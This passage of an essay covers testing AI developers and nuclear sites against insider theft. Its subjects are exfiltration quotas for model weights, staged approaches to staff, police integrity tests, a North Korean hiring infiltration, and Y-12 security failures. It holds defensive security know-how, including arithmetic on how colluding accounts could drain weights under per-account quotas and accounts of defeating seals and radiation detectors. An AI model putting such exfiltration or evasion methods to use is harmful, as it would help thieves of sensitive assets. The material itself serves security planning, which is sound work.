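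The ECB does not grade these tests as a pass or a fail, because it wants banks to learn from them. RAND's SL3 is stricter, since a system fails if either of its two security layers fails. Ungraded tests seem better for a company's first few exercises, when people who fear a bad grade have a reason to make the test easy. But a company that has promised outsiders a certain level of security needs a pass-or-fail test.

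### What to measure

A company can ask five questions about each thing the tester did:

- Did a control or a colleague refuse it?
- Did any system log it?
- Did a person notice it and think it suspicious?
- How long did that take, counting from the tester's action?
- How long was it from then until someone restricted the tester's access or otherwise stopped them?

An automatic alert that nobody reads counts as logged but not noticed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) explains how to tell the difference. The security staff add their own actions to the testers' timeline, then search the logs for steps they missed at the time and explain why they missed them. Sometimes the system that recorded the attack had not been connected to the monitoring.

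The results for the invented developer might look like this after 12 weeks:

| What the tester did | Refused? | Logged? | Noticed? | Time to notice | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to open the storage for the dummy weights | Yes | Yes | No | Not within 12 weeks | None |
| Asked a colleague to share their access | Yes | No | Yes | Same day | None, as the colleague did not report it |
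| Copied dummy research notes to a personal account | No | Yes | Yes | 19 days | 2 days |
| Entered a restricted room | No | Yes | No | Not within 12 weeks | None |

The first two rows both ended in refusals, but nobody looked into the failed attempt on the storage, and the colleague who sensibly said no didn't tell anyone, so a real thief could have kept trying. Counting only refusals would make these results look better than they were. An average detection time would also mislead, because the 9.5-day figure covers only the two actions that someone noticed and leaves out the two that nobody did. It would be better to report that staff noticed two of the four actions within 12 weeks.

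### How much could leave through one account, or fifty?

Nineteen days is far too slow if the tester is copying weights over a fast connection. At one gigabit per second, copying a 1 TB file takes a little over two hours. At SL3, RAND would prevent this by capping the total output of the server that holds the weights, for example at 1% of the model's size per year.

RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example of such a limit:

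400 KB × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 3.5 GB a year

For a 1 TB model, this is 0.35% a year, comfortably below 1%. In the 21 days that the invented developer took to notice and stop the copying of research notes, about 200 MB could have left. (RAND also describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is nearly 900 bits per second, so a company should work from the hourly figure.)

The monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher is more generous than the hourly limit, which would release only about 0.3 GB a month. RAND would also cap the number of accounts that have a quota, for example at 50. If everyone used their full quota, the total would be:

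50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

At full quota, one account could take 12 GB a year, slightly more than the 10 GB (1% of the model) that the limit allows for everyone together. Fifty accounts could take 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the model and 60 times the limit. At that rate they would have the whole model in 20 months, while one account would need more than 80 years.

A thief may not need all of it, though. Models still work fairly well when each of their numbers is stored in only 4 bits, which makes the file much smaller. Partly for this reason, the safety margin that RAND advises is to treat the useful part as at most a tenth of the model's current size. For a 1 TB model, this would be 100 GB:

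| Accounts used together | Output per year | Share of the 1 TB model | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GB | 1.2% | 8 years 4 months |
| 2 | 24 GB | 2.4% | 4 years 2 months |
| 10 | 120 GB | 12% | 10 months |
| 50 | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |

On the same assumption, the limit of 400 KB an hour would release 3.5% of the useful part each year, so it would no longer meet the 1% target.

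Suppose a tester with one account tries to take more than 1 GB in a month, and the server cuts the account off. The company has learned that the quota for that account works. But the server would have cut the account off whether or not the company adds up the output of all its accounts.

Adding a second tester does not solve this by itself. Two testers could take 6 GB over three months within their quotas. Even a working limit on the total would not stop them, because it allows everyone together 10 GB a year. The control team could instead set up a copy of the system with dummy weights and a lower total limit of 1.5 GB. If two accounts then try to take 1 GB each, both stay within their own quotas, so only a working limit on the total will stop them.

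Two testers can also check how well the defences work against collusion. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. A tester acting alone can check whether the system enforces this rule, and whether a colleague approves a strange request without reading it. If two testers work together, one can satisfy the rule by approving the other's request. The exercise then tests the remaining defences, such as having security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, as RAND recommends.

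The experts RAND consulted disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. An insider exercise can help show whether a limit is effective by having a tester try to get around it. To learn how much the limit hinders legitimate work, the company would have to ask the researchers who are subject to it.

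## How does a test work when staff are recruited as testers or approached as targets?

A company has to involve its own staff to find out whether they would help a thief or report one. Police forces have decades of experience with staged temptations and have published some of the results. Much less public evidence exists about planted applicants, staged approaches to staff, and trusted employees who play the thief, so anyone planning one of these exercises has to rely mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong.

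### An employee who plays the thief

Suppose an AI developer asks an engineer who has worked there for four years to try to take a set of dummy research notes. The control team and the engineer first agree on a time limit, the methods the engineer may use and any colleagues to leave alone. The engineer then works from their own desk with their own account and badge, and keeps a log, as a hired tester would.

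An engineer who has worked at a company for four years knows which manager approves requests from a phone between meetings and which alert goes off so often that nobody reads it. Colleagues also trust the engineer, and a hired tester would need weeks to earn that trust. *Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) describes how the New York Police Department's Internal Affairs Bureau built this kind of familiarity before a test. The bureau would rent an apartment for a few weeks and have two undercover officers pose as a married couple. They staged several arguments so that the officers under suspicion got used to visiting before the real test began.

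The company can measure everything it would with a hired tester, and also how often colleagues bend a rule for someone they like. For example, if a second person has to approve an export, the engineer can ask a friend to approve it without explaining why. The result depends heavily on who asks, since a popular engineer will get favours that a newcomer would not.

The engineer could also use the exercise as cover for a real theft. This risk is small, but the control team should check the engineer's log against the system's own records. Newham reports that Internal Affairs drafts its investigators instead of taking volunteers, and looks into their debts and lifestyles. An AI developer shouldn't draft someone to deceive their friends, but it could screen its testers in the same way.

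The engineer needs protection from suspicion during and after the test. A signed authorisation should state what they may do, and an outside lawyer should keep a copy in case the executive who approved the exercise leaves. The control team should step in before anyone suspends the engineer. It should also correct the records afterwards, because software that scores employees for unusual behaviour could otherwise keep flagging the engineer as a risk.

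Blame from colleagues is harder to prevent. The best evidence comes from a survey of about 40 former Internal Affairs members, described in the *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) by the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, which monitors the NYPD's anti-corruption work. Many had disliked being drafted because they feared the label "rat", but most said later that the posting had not harmed their long-term relationships with other officers.

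That is only mildly reassuring for the engineer, because other officers could see that the department had drafted these investigators, while an engineer who volunteered to trick a friend has less of an excuse. The company can help by promising in advance not to discipline anyone who is fooled, and by reporting results without names. The engineer should probably also be allowed to explain the test to the friend in person before the friend reads about it in a report.

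### A stranger who asks for help

The stranger in a staged approach might pose as a recruiter, investor, journalist or researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the real version elicitation, a conversation that seems innocent but is meant to draw out information. They think AI researchers are especially susceptible because their field values open discussion and they may not know which technical details are secret. Remote work increases the risk because people have fewer chances to ask a colleague whether they really sent an email.

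The control team first chooses a group of employees, such as everyone who works on training efficiency, then agrees on a cover story and decides what the tester may ask for. A good choice is a harmless invented detail planted in the company's internal documents, so that nobody gives away a real secret. The tester starts with questions that anyone could answer from published papers and moves gradually towards the planted detail. The tester should stop as soon as an employee reveals the detail or agrees to reveal it, and should not offer money, because that would turn the approach into a staged temptation.

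The number of employees who report an approach is a more useful measure than the number who refuse, because a single report lets the security team warn everyone, while refusals only slow a determined recruiter down. If 95% of employees refuse, the recruiter has to approach 20 people on average to find one who helps. If training raises that to 98%, the recruiter has to approach 50, which takes only a few more evenings of writing messages.

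Suppose each employee has a chance *a* of helping and a chance *r* of reporting the approach straight away, and nobody does both. If the recruiter keeps going until one of these happens, the chance that the report comes first is:

r ÷ (r + a)

If 5% of staff approached help and 10% report it, the company hears of the approach before anyone helps about 67% of the time. If 30% report, this rises to 86%. If nobody reports, the chance is zero however many people refuse. Otherwise, more refusals improve the company's odds by lowering *a*, the share who help.

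The formula assumes that people report at once. If the first report takes two weeks and the recruiter writes to 20 people in the first two days, the warning will come too late for most of them. The company should therefore record the time to the first report and the time from that report to a warning. The average time to report matters less, since one report is enough. The company should also count people who answered the questions without noticing anything odd, because they never decided whether to refuse.

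Real recruiters often write to AI researchers, so a security team that asks for a report of every message will soon have too many to read. It would be better to ask for reports only when a stranger wants unpublished details or offers paid "consulting". In a staged approach, the tester will also learn who is looking for another job, which is none of the security team's business. Worse, the exercise produces a list of the employees who are easiest to manipulate. That list would be useful to a real spy, so the company should keep only the totals and destroy the names.

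Posing as a journalist is the riskiest cover for a tester. Employees may have a good reason to tell the press about a danger the company is hiding, and they may keep quiet if they suspect that every reporter is a tester. A tester posing as an investor or a fellow researcher can test much the same thing with less harm.

### What police forces have learned from staged temptations

According to the Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*, the NYPD seems to have introduced integrity tests, which are staged temptations, in the 1970s, after a corruption inquiry had more success with undercover police than with ordinary investigation. *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a brief from DCAF, a Geneva-based centre that studies the governance of police and armed forces, lists Australia, Hungary and Romania among the other countries that use these tests.

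In one NYPD test that Newham describes, investigators stage a car accident with a driver who seems to need medical attention. A police officer has to list the contents of the car and keep them safe. The investigators have left cash, drugs or other valuables inside, and a hidden camera records whether the officer takes anything. The investigators survey the site beforehand and tell prosecutors about the test, partly to stay within the law on entrapment. Officers who pass are not supposed to find out that it was a test.

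A random test can involve any police officer on duty and is mainly meant to deter misconduct. A targeted test is aimed at someone already under suspicion, to catch or clear them. The two can be hard to tell apart. In one test described as random, an undercover officer dressed as a nurse handed a passing policeman a bag containing cash, but investigators had chosen the spot, near a hospital, because of complaints about thefts in the area.

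The NYPD has been secretive about its results. Charles Campisi, then head of Internal Affairs, said in 2003 that it ran about 1,000 tests a year, in which about 12 or 13 officers committed a crime, 23 to 30 broke a regulation and six or seven supervisors failed in their duties. But the department's own annual report for 2002 listed 486 tests and 54 failures, of which 15 were criminal, 36 procedural and three supervisory, according to Baker and McGinty (2010) in The New York Times. Neither source explains the gap or separates random tests from targeted ones.

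New South Wales copied much of the New York model but tested only people under suspicion. The NYPD has also run tests that provoke officers to see whether they lose their temper. *Good Cops*, a City Journal article that favours the programme, describes these tests.

| Programme | Who faced the test | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYPD, yearly figure given in 2003 (Newham) | Random and targeted combined | About 1,000 | 41 to 50 (4–5%) |
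| NYPD, 2002 (Baker and McGinty) | Random and targeted combined | 486 | 54 (11%) |
| NYPD provocation tests, one year (City Journal) | Mostly officers thought to have a short temper | About 90 | 4 (4%) |
| New South Wales, up to 1999 (Parliament of Australia) | People under suspicion | 90 | About 33 (37%) |

The rate in New South Wales is high because investigators already had a reason to suspect the people they tested, so these percentages do not measure how honest each force was. Of the New South Wales operations, 27% ended in a clear pass, 24% were inconclusive or abandoned, and 12% led to further investigation. A company that tests a suspected employee should expect an unclear result fairly often.

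In New York, two-thirds of the test failures in 2002 were procedural, involving carelessness or rule-breaking short of a crime. There are gentler ways to find such problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers seeking the third of RAND's levels for protecting algorithmic insights conduct random spot checks of how staff handle sensitive material. A spot check can find confidential notes left on a desk without anyone tempting a colleague to steal them.

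### Do random tests deter?

Random tests find little, so the case for them depends on deterrence. Campisi cited a Columbia University survey in which officers guessed that the NYPD ran about 6,000 tests a year, when the real number was about 1,000. If each test involved one officer in a force of 55,000, a given officer would be tested about once in 55 years at the real rate, and about once in nine years at the rate officers guessed. To preserve the deterrent, the department kept the number secret and showed recruits videos of officers failing. For the same reason, Internal Affairs was delighted when the head of a police union threatened to tell his members about the tests.

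The survey shows that officers overestimated the number of tests, but it does not show that they stole less. Campisi also said that complaints of serious misconduct had fallen by half in ten years. But the department introduced random drug tests and other reforms in the same period, and Internal Affairs decided which complaints were serious. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, obtained department figures showing that tips about misconduct tripled between 1994 and 2006 while serious investigations fell from 2,258 to 1,057. Police officials attributed the rise in tips to email, a new city phone line and a greater willingness to report. They may be right, but the drop in investigations is still weak evidence that corruption fell.

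According to the Parliament of Australia, the accounting firm KPMG found in 1996 that the results of the New York police department's random tests did not justify their cost. The department moved towards targeted tests but kept some random ones. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption later reviewed tests from 1998 and 1999 and found that the random scenarios had become so routine that officers might recognise them. The department replied that even a recognisable test deters misconduct. This seems only partly right, because officers who can recognise the tests can also tell when they are not being tested.

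An AI developer would have even more trouble keeping its test scenarios unfamiliar to staff, because a few thousand employees share the same chat channels. If one of them finds a suspiciously tempting file, half the company may know about it within a day.

Some decoys avoid this problem because they help detect leaks without encouraging anyone to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend one such decoy, the "canary trap", at the fourth of their levels. Different teams get slightly different versions of a sensitive document, such as a recipe for training a model. If one version turns up outside the company, the security team knows which team's copy leaked. The drawback is that a researcher might waste a week on a false setting in the document.

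### Integrity questionnaires

Integrity questionnaires are much cheaper than staged temptations. The employer predicts how applicants will act by scoring their answers to questions about their attitudes and sometimes their past behaviour.

Researchers measure such predictions with a correlation, where 0 means the score predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. An influential 1993 review by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt put the correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41, which is high for a hiring test. Van Iddekinge and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with stricter rules about which studies to include, and found a correlation of only 0.15 with job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by companies that publish the tests and 0.12 in studies by others.

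For misconduct at work, the 2012 correlation was 0.32 overall, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and only 0.15 when researchers used company records. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because people who admit to bad behaviour on one questionnaire tend to admit to it on another. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in misconduct between people. That could help a supermarket that hires thousands of cashiers and loses a little money to many of them. It is much less useful to an AI developer looking for one spy among a thousand researchers, particularly as a trained spy would know which answers to give.

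### The applicant who was not who he said he was

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to resist scams, announced that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. Its chief executive described the incident with unusual frankness in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024).

The company had held four video interviews and confirmed that the person on screen matched the photograph on the application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check came back clear because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. The company then posted a laptop to an address that Sjouwerman likened to a "laptop farm", where an accomplice keeps laptops running so that workers abroad can log in to them. Sjouwerman conceded that the background check seemed inadequate, that the names used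 were inconsistent, and that the company may not have vetted the references properly.

Security software on the laptop began raising alerts at 9:55 in the evening on 15 July. The security staff contacted the new hire, who blamed a router problem and then said he could not take a call. They cut the laptop off at about 10:20. Sjouwerman says the company lost no data, partly because new employees start with very restricted access and cannot reach the systems that run its products.

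The response was quick, but the operative made it easier by loading malicious software as soon as the laptop arrived. Sjouwerman notes that fake workers in this scheme usually do the job and send much of their salary to the North Korean government. The hiring checks had already failed to stop the operative, and someone who quietly did the job for a year would not have set off the same alerts.

Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reported that many such applicants use AI to disguise their voices or faces on calls. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and said North Korean workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies, including a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The next month, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm from her home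 in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that reached more than 300 companies. In December 2025 Amazon's security chief said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

Most of these workers seem to have wanted salaries more than secrets, but AI developers also have to worry about applicants who want the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "candidate placement" as a costly but highly effective method. A state trains its own people to be strong applicants for sensitive jobs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders what the field should work on. The resulting priorities include personnel vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, but some of the paper's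 writers disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming.

### Testing the hiring process

To imitate the KnowBe4 case, a tester submits a job application with several deliberate faults, such as an employer that never existed, a referee who can only be reached by email, and a delivery address far from the applicant's stated home. The control team records which faults the recruiters or the background-check firm notice, at what stage, and whether they tell the security team. Rejecting the applicant without reporting the faults protects the company only for now, because the same person may apply again under another name.

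The tester should never use a real person's identity without consent. Altering the tester's own history is safer, though lawyers still need to approve it. The job should be an invented vacancy, or one of several identical openings, so that no real applicant loses out. The company can stop the test when it makes an offer, then use an ordinary test with employee-level access to find out what a new starter could reach. If the test continues to the first day of work, it should include a version in which the new hire behaves perfectly, because a tester who immediately sets off an alarm would only test the kind of detection that worked at KnowBe4.

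The worst side effect may be that recruiters who have just been fooled start to distrust applicants with a foreign accent or a poor video connection, nearly all of whom will be genuine. The company should track how many real applicants recruiters wrongly flag, as well as how many planted ones they miss.

### Does a test create the misconduct it records?

Critics make this charge mainly against staged temptations. If nobody had left cash in the car, the officer would not have stolen it that day. A lawyer for a New York police union told City Journal that "cops baiting other cops is bad."

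Supporters have a good argument for testing when the crime leaves no witness. Newham notes that corruption usually involves two guilty parties, neither of whom will report the other, and that a theft from a crime scene may have no witness at all. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001) surveyed the country's eight police forces about their programmes. Three ran targeted tests, which were successful enough at finding misconduct that the researchers suggested they might be essential. None ran random tests, because of legal, ethical and practical concerns. Senior officers seem to prefer targeted tests too. *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* (2006) surveyed 114 mostly Australian managers and found very high support for targeted tests in serious cases, but only moderate support for random ones. The survey did not cover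 the junior officers who would face most of the tests.

A committee of the Parliament of Australia recommended tests for federal police, preferably targeted ones, after hearing arguments for and against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that tests prevent corruption and thought they mostly catch "bad apples". Jim Torr of the federal police union warned that a corrupt boss could use a test to get rid of a whistleblower, for example by sending a junior officer obscene emails and then punishing the officer for breaking internet use rules.

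Whether a test creates misconduct depends a good deal on whether people meet the same temptation in their normal work. *Integrity testing*, a Griffith University text, says a court would probably treat an inducement as entrapment if it is not a normal feature of the job. The bag of cash outside the hospital meets this standard fairly well, because people had already complained of thefts there. A confidential file in a folder with the wrong permissions is an ordinary event at an AI developer, but a stranger offering an engineer a million dollars is not. An engineer who hesitates over such an offer has not shown that they would ever have looked for a buyer.

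The objection also matters less if nobody is punished. In a staged approach, the company can count reports and take no further action. A temptation aimed at one suspected employee is an investigation, and an AI developer should first put its reason in writing and get approval from someone outside that employee's chain of command. These requirements would make Torr's scenario harder to carry out.

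## What have insider tests shown at nuclear sites?

Nuclear regulators have planned for insider threats for decades. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material that investigators have explained. But most of the test results that regulators publish concern armed attacks by outsiders. Results from insider tests are mostly secret, and the few public ones come from small or informal trials.

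### The insider in the design basis threat

American nuclear power plants must be able to defeat an imagined attacker called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, defines this threat in a regulation. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives and are willing to die. They may have help from a passive insider, who gives them information, or an active one, who might open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting.

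The regulation separately lists "an internal threat" but does not define the term, which presumably means an insider who acts without outside attackers. The NRC's web page *Threat Assessment* states that most of the analysis behind these threats is not public.

*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), classifies insiders more finely. It adds the unwitting insider, whom someone else exploits, and divides active insiders into violent and non-violent ones. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if they are likely to be identified. A camera that reliably shows who opened a vault may therefore be enough to stop that person, but stopping a violent insider would require force.

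Guards are insiders too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards were responsible for 41% of the thefts.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests each plant against the design basis threat every three years with a "force-on-force" inspection. Its inspectors walk around the site, read the security procedures and work through possible attacks on a model of the plant. They then write attack plans aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from active-duty US special operations forces. A mock attack team tries to reach the safety equipment and pretend to destroy enough of it to damage the reactor, using electronic equipment in place of bullets and explosives. A second group of guards fights the mock attackers while the plant's normal guards protect the real site.

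Attackers who follow such a plan have much of the information that a passive insider could give them. The NRC does not publish whether any of the attacks also included an active insider, such as an employee who lets the attackers in. The guards also know they are in an exercise. The exercise is a good test of how well they fight, but reveals little about whether anyone would notice a colleague preparing a theft.

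The latest results are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. The agency held 18 of these inspections, each with two planned exercises, but cancelled three exercises because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. The defenders were effective in 30 of the remaining 33. One was marginal, meaning the attackers destroyed some but not all of the equipment they needed to, and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. The number of inspections seems fairly steady, since Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) also gives 18 for 2023.

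Failing an exercise has mild official consequences. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "Green" finding, the NRC's least serious grade, which requires no further NRC action once the plant has fixed the problem. After 2028, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself and instead watch a single exercise run by the plant.

The NRC's other inspections are more relevant to insider threats. At power plants in 2025, it found two problems in 12 inspections of how plants decide whom to trust with access, three in 53 inspections of access control, and two in 25 inspections of how plants track nuclear material. The rate was much higher for cybersecurity, with 41 problems in 26 inspections, but the public figures do not separate weaknesses that an employee could exploit from those open to an outside hacker.

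The NRC also regulates two factories that process highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. It found three violations there, all minor and all in access control. The details are in a nonpublic annex. The low counts may mean that the controls are good, or that inspectors mostly checked procedures rather than trying to get past the controls.

There may be few realistic insider tests to report because, as Bunn and Sagan explain, such a test could endanger the plant or the tester. The tester might have to sneak past armed guards, and warning the guards would spoil the test.

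### Can someone carry the material out?

Another kind of test checks whether someone who already has the material can leave with it. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an insider takes a large amount at once, from protracted theft, in which they repeatedly take amounts too small for the site's measurements to detect. In protracted theft, the insider may carry each amount out immediately or hide the amounts on site and remove them all later.

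Several controls are supposed to prevent the theft of nuclear material. Staff count and measure the material periodically, and put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. Exits have radiation detectors, and metal detectors to catch the shielding that a thief might use to block the radiation. The IAEA advises sites to search people during evacuations too, including drills, because a thief could use the confusion to get out.

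The IAEA suggests evaluating these controls by pairing a particular target with a particular kind of insider, then listing everything that person would have to do and every control they would meet. Testing each control shows how likely it is to detect the insider. A site can do much of this evaluation on paper.

Bunn and Sagan report one informal test of an exit detector. The manufacturer gave a security expert from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, a radioactive sample it was confident the machine would detect. The expert carried it through undetected three times out of five, which shows that the manufacturer was overconfident. Bunn heard the story from a Livermore security expert. Five attempts are too few to measure a detection rate, since two detections in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

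They also cite a much larger study of seals, in which researchers examined 120 types in commercial and government use and found a way to defeat every one without the usual inspections revealing it. Defeating a seal took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store. Some sophisticated seals did worse than simple ones when used as they are in practice.

A thief who has to pass a weak detector many times may still get caught. If it detects the material with probability *p* on each trip, the chance of at least one detection in *n* trips is:

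1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If trips are independent, a 40% chance of detection per trip gives a 92% chance of getting caught at least once in five trips. But an insider can choose when to make them. Bunn visited a Russian institute in the mid-2000s where staff had to pass an American radiation detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off. Everyone who worked there knew this. A test on another day would have found both detectors working, but an insider could have waited until Thursday.

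### Y-12: the guards who saw the test

The Energy Department owns the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. The department runs its own security tests. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by its Office of Inspector General, describes the best-documented failure of such a test.

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended the site against four mock attacks. Live tests there cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and checked some of the simulations with live tests. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. The guards won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

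The Inspector General found that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. But inspectors who viewed the simulations concluded that certain early events would have revealed to a guard which attack was beginning, and the Inspector General called the results "tainted". The guards' four victories would probably have looked like good news if nobody had written down a prediction beforehand.

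Inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described improper help with tests at Y-12 and neighbouring sites going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and swapped in the best-prepared guards. Some guards had allegedly disabled the sensors that recorded when they were "shot", for example by covering them with tape or mud.

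The evidence for these older incidents is weaker than for the 2003 test. The Inspector General found the witnesses credible but could find no documents that supported or contradicted them, and two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. But a company official had admitted using extra standby guards in past tests. Wackenhut had helped plan the tests its own guards took part in, and the Inspector General recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement. The NRC's plan to let power plants run their own exercises raises a similar concern.

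The mock attackers in these tests played outsiders, so none of these was an insider test. But the people who spoiled the 2003 test had legitimate access to the site, and someone had let them see test information they should not have had. An organisation that wants to test insiders has to keep the plan secret from the people most able to find it.

### Y-12: the protesters who reached the uranium

Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear site and reached the building where it stores its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside of the building and hammered on the wall. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) explains how multiple controls failed at once.

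The fence alarms worked, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. A guard in the building used a movable camera instead, against the rules, and missed the protesters although they appeared in the picture. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance, since workers often turned up at night without warning.

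Some of these failures had been developing for a long time. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had apparently tired of checking them. Staff tested only whether security equipment was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Separate contractors managed the equipment and the guards, and the government based its favourable reports on the contractors' self-assessments. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, not the guards who were supposed to respond.

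The protesters were outsiders, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that an insider helped them. The slow response and the missing barriers around the building mainly show weaknesses in keeping outsiders away. The broken equipment matters for insiders too, because an employee might know which camera was out of order and that guards no longer took the alarms seriously. But an insider with permission to enter the building would not have needed to cut the fences, so the break-in provides little evidence about whether such a person could have taken uranium out.

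The department sent inspectors to test the guards after the break-in, and this test leaked as well. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reported that a copy of a written test was found in a patrol vehicle on 29 August, the night before guards were due to take it, and that the contractor had passed the questions and answers to many of its staff, including some of the guards. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that investigators found no proof of intent to cheat, though they doubted the contractor's witnesses.

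Unclear instructions and rules may have been part of the cause. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, a summary of the case, notes that the email with the test contained a request for comments on whether the questions suited Y-12, but no clear instructions to keep them secret. The department's rule on "trusted agents", people who may know about a test in advance, did not specifically mention written tests.

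### Ten lessons, and the cases behind them

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from security failures, most of which happened outside the nuclear industry. Some of these cases support the lessons better than others.

| Lesson | A main case | How well the case supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not assume your own staff are loyal | Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984 | Strongly, though officials had seen a risk and she overruled them |
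| Background checks are not enough | In 2004 robbers held two Northern Bank managers' families hostage and made the managers help take £26 million | Strongly, because a check at hiring cannot prevent later coercion |
| People miss obvious warning signs | Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan received good reviews despite openly defending suicide bombers, then killed 13 people in 2009 | Strongly, but it does not show how often such signs come to nothing |
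| Insiders can conspire | Russia's security service said it stopped a group from stealing 18.5 kg of enriched uranium in 1998 | Partly, because the agency was claiming credit for itself |
| Do not rely on one control | The exit detector and the 120 seals | Strongly for the seals, weakly for the detector |
| Security culture matters | The detector switched off on Thursdays, and the 2012 break-in | Strongly, though the break-in involved outsiders |
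| Insiders learn to avoid controls | Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in the FBI, searched its database for his own name | Strongly |
| People break security rules | The tests at Y-12 before 2004 | Partly, because Bunn and Sagan present disputed testimony as fact |
| Insiders can do harm without malice | A government scientist apparently posted anthrax in 2001 to draw attention to the threat, and five people died | Weakly, because posting anthrax is hardly an innocent mistake |
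| Prepare for failure as well as trying to prevent it | The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 | By analogy only, because it was an accident |

John Deutch is a better example of the ninth lesson. He was a CIA director who handled highly classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Bunn and Sagan mention him only briefly.

A nuclear case also supports the third lesson. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access, though not to the most sensitive areas. Mobley called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the fellow union members who heard these remarks reported them. Yemen later arrested Mobley over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. A staged test might have revealed earlier that workers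 were reluctant to report, though it would have to use something less inflammatory than talk of holy war.

The fourth lesson seems the most neglected. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. But about 10% of the crimes in one database involved such a group. The IAEA accepts that collusion is hard to test because so many combinations of people are possible, and suggests testing the measures that make collusion difficult, such as dividing up duties.

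Bunn and Sagan deliberately drew all ten lessons from failures. Their cases are good evidence that a control can fail, but cannot show how often it fails or whether the proposed remedy works.

### Did the changes work?

The clearest changes came after the 2012 break-in at Y-12. The site reclassified its cameras as critical equipment within a day and began repairs, although one repaired camera broke again within days. It also worked to reduce false alarms, and the government put the guards and the equipment under one contractor. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a later Inspector General's finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security and access control systems.

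Those repairs mostly protect against outsiders. To guard against insiders, nuclear sites rely on the two-person rule, exit searches and personnel reliability programmes, but the public record does not show that tests led sites to adopt these measures.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material. The IAEA wants both people to have a clear view of the material and each other, and enough training to recognise when something is wrong. It warns that friends become complacent and advises managers to rotate the pairs. Opening the vault at Northern Bank also took two people, but the robbers coerced both, so rotation would not have helped there.

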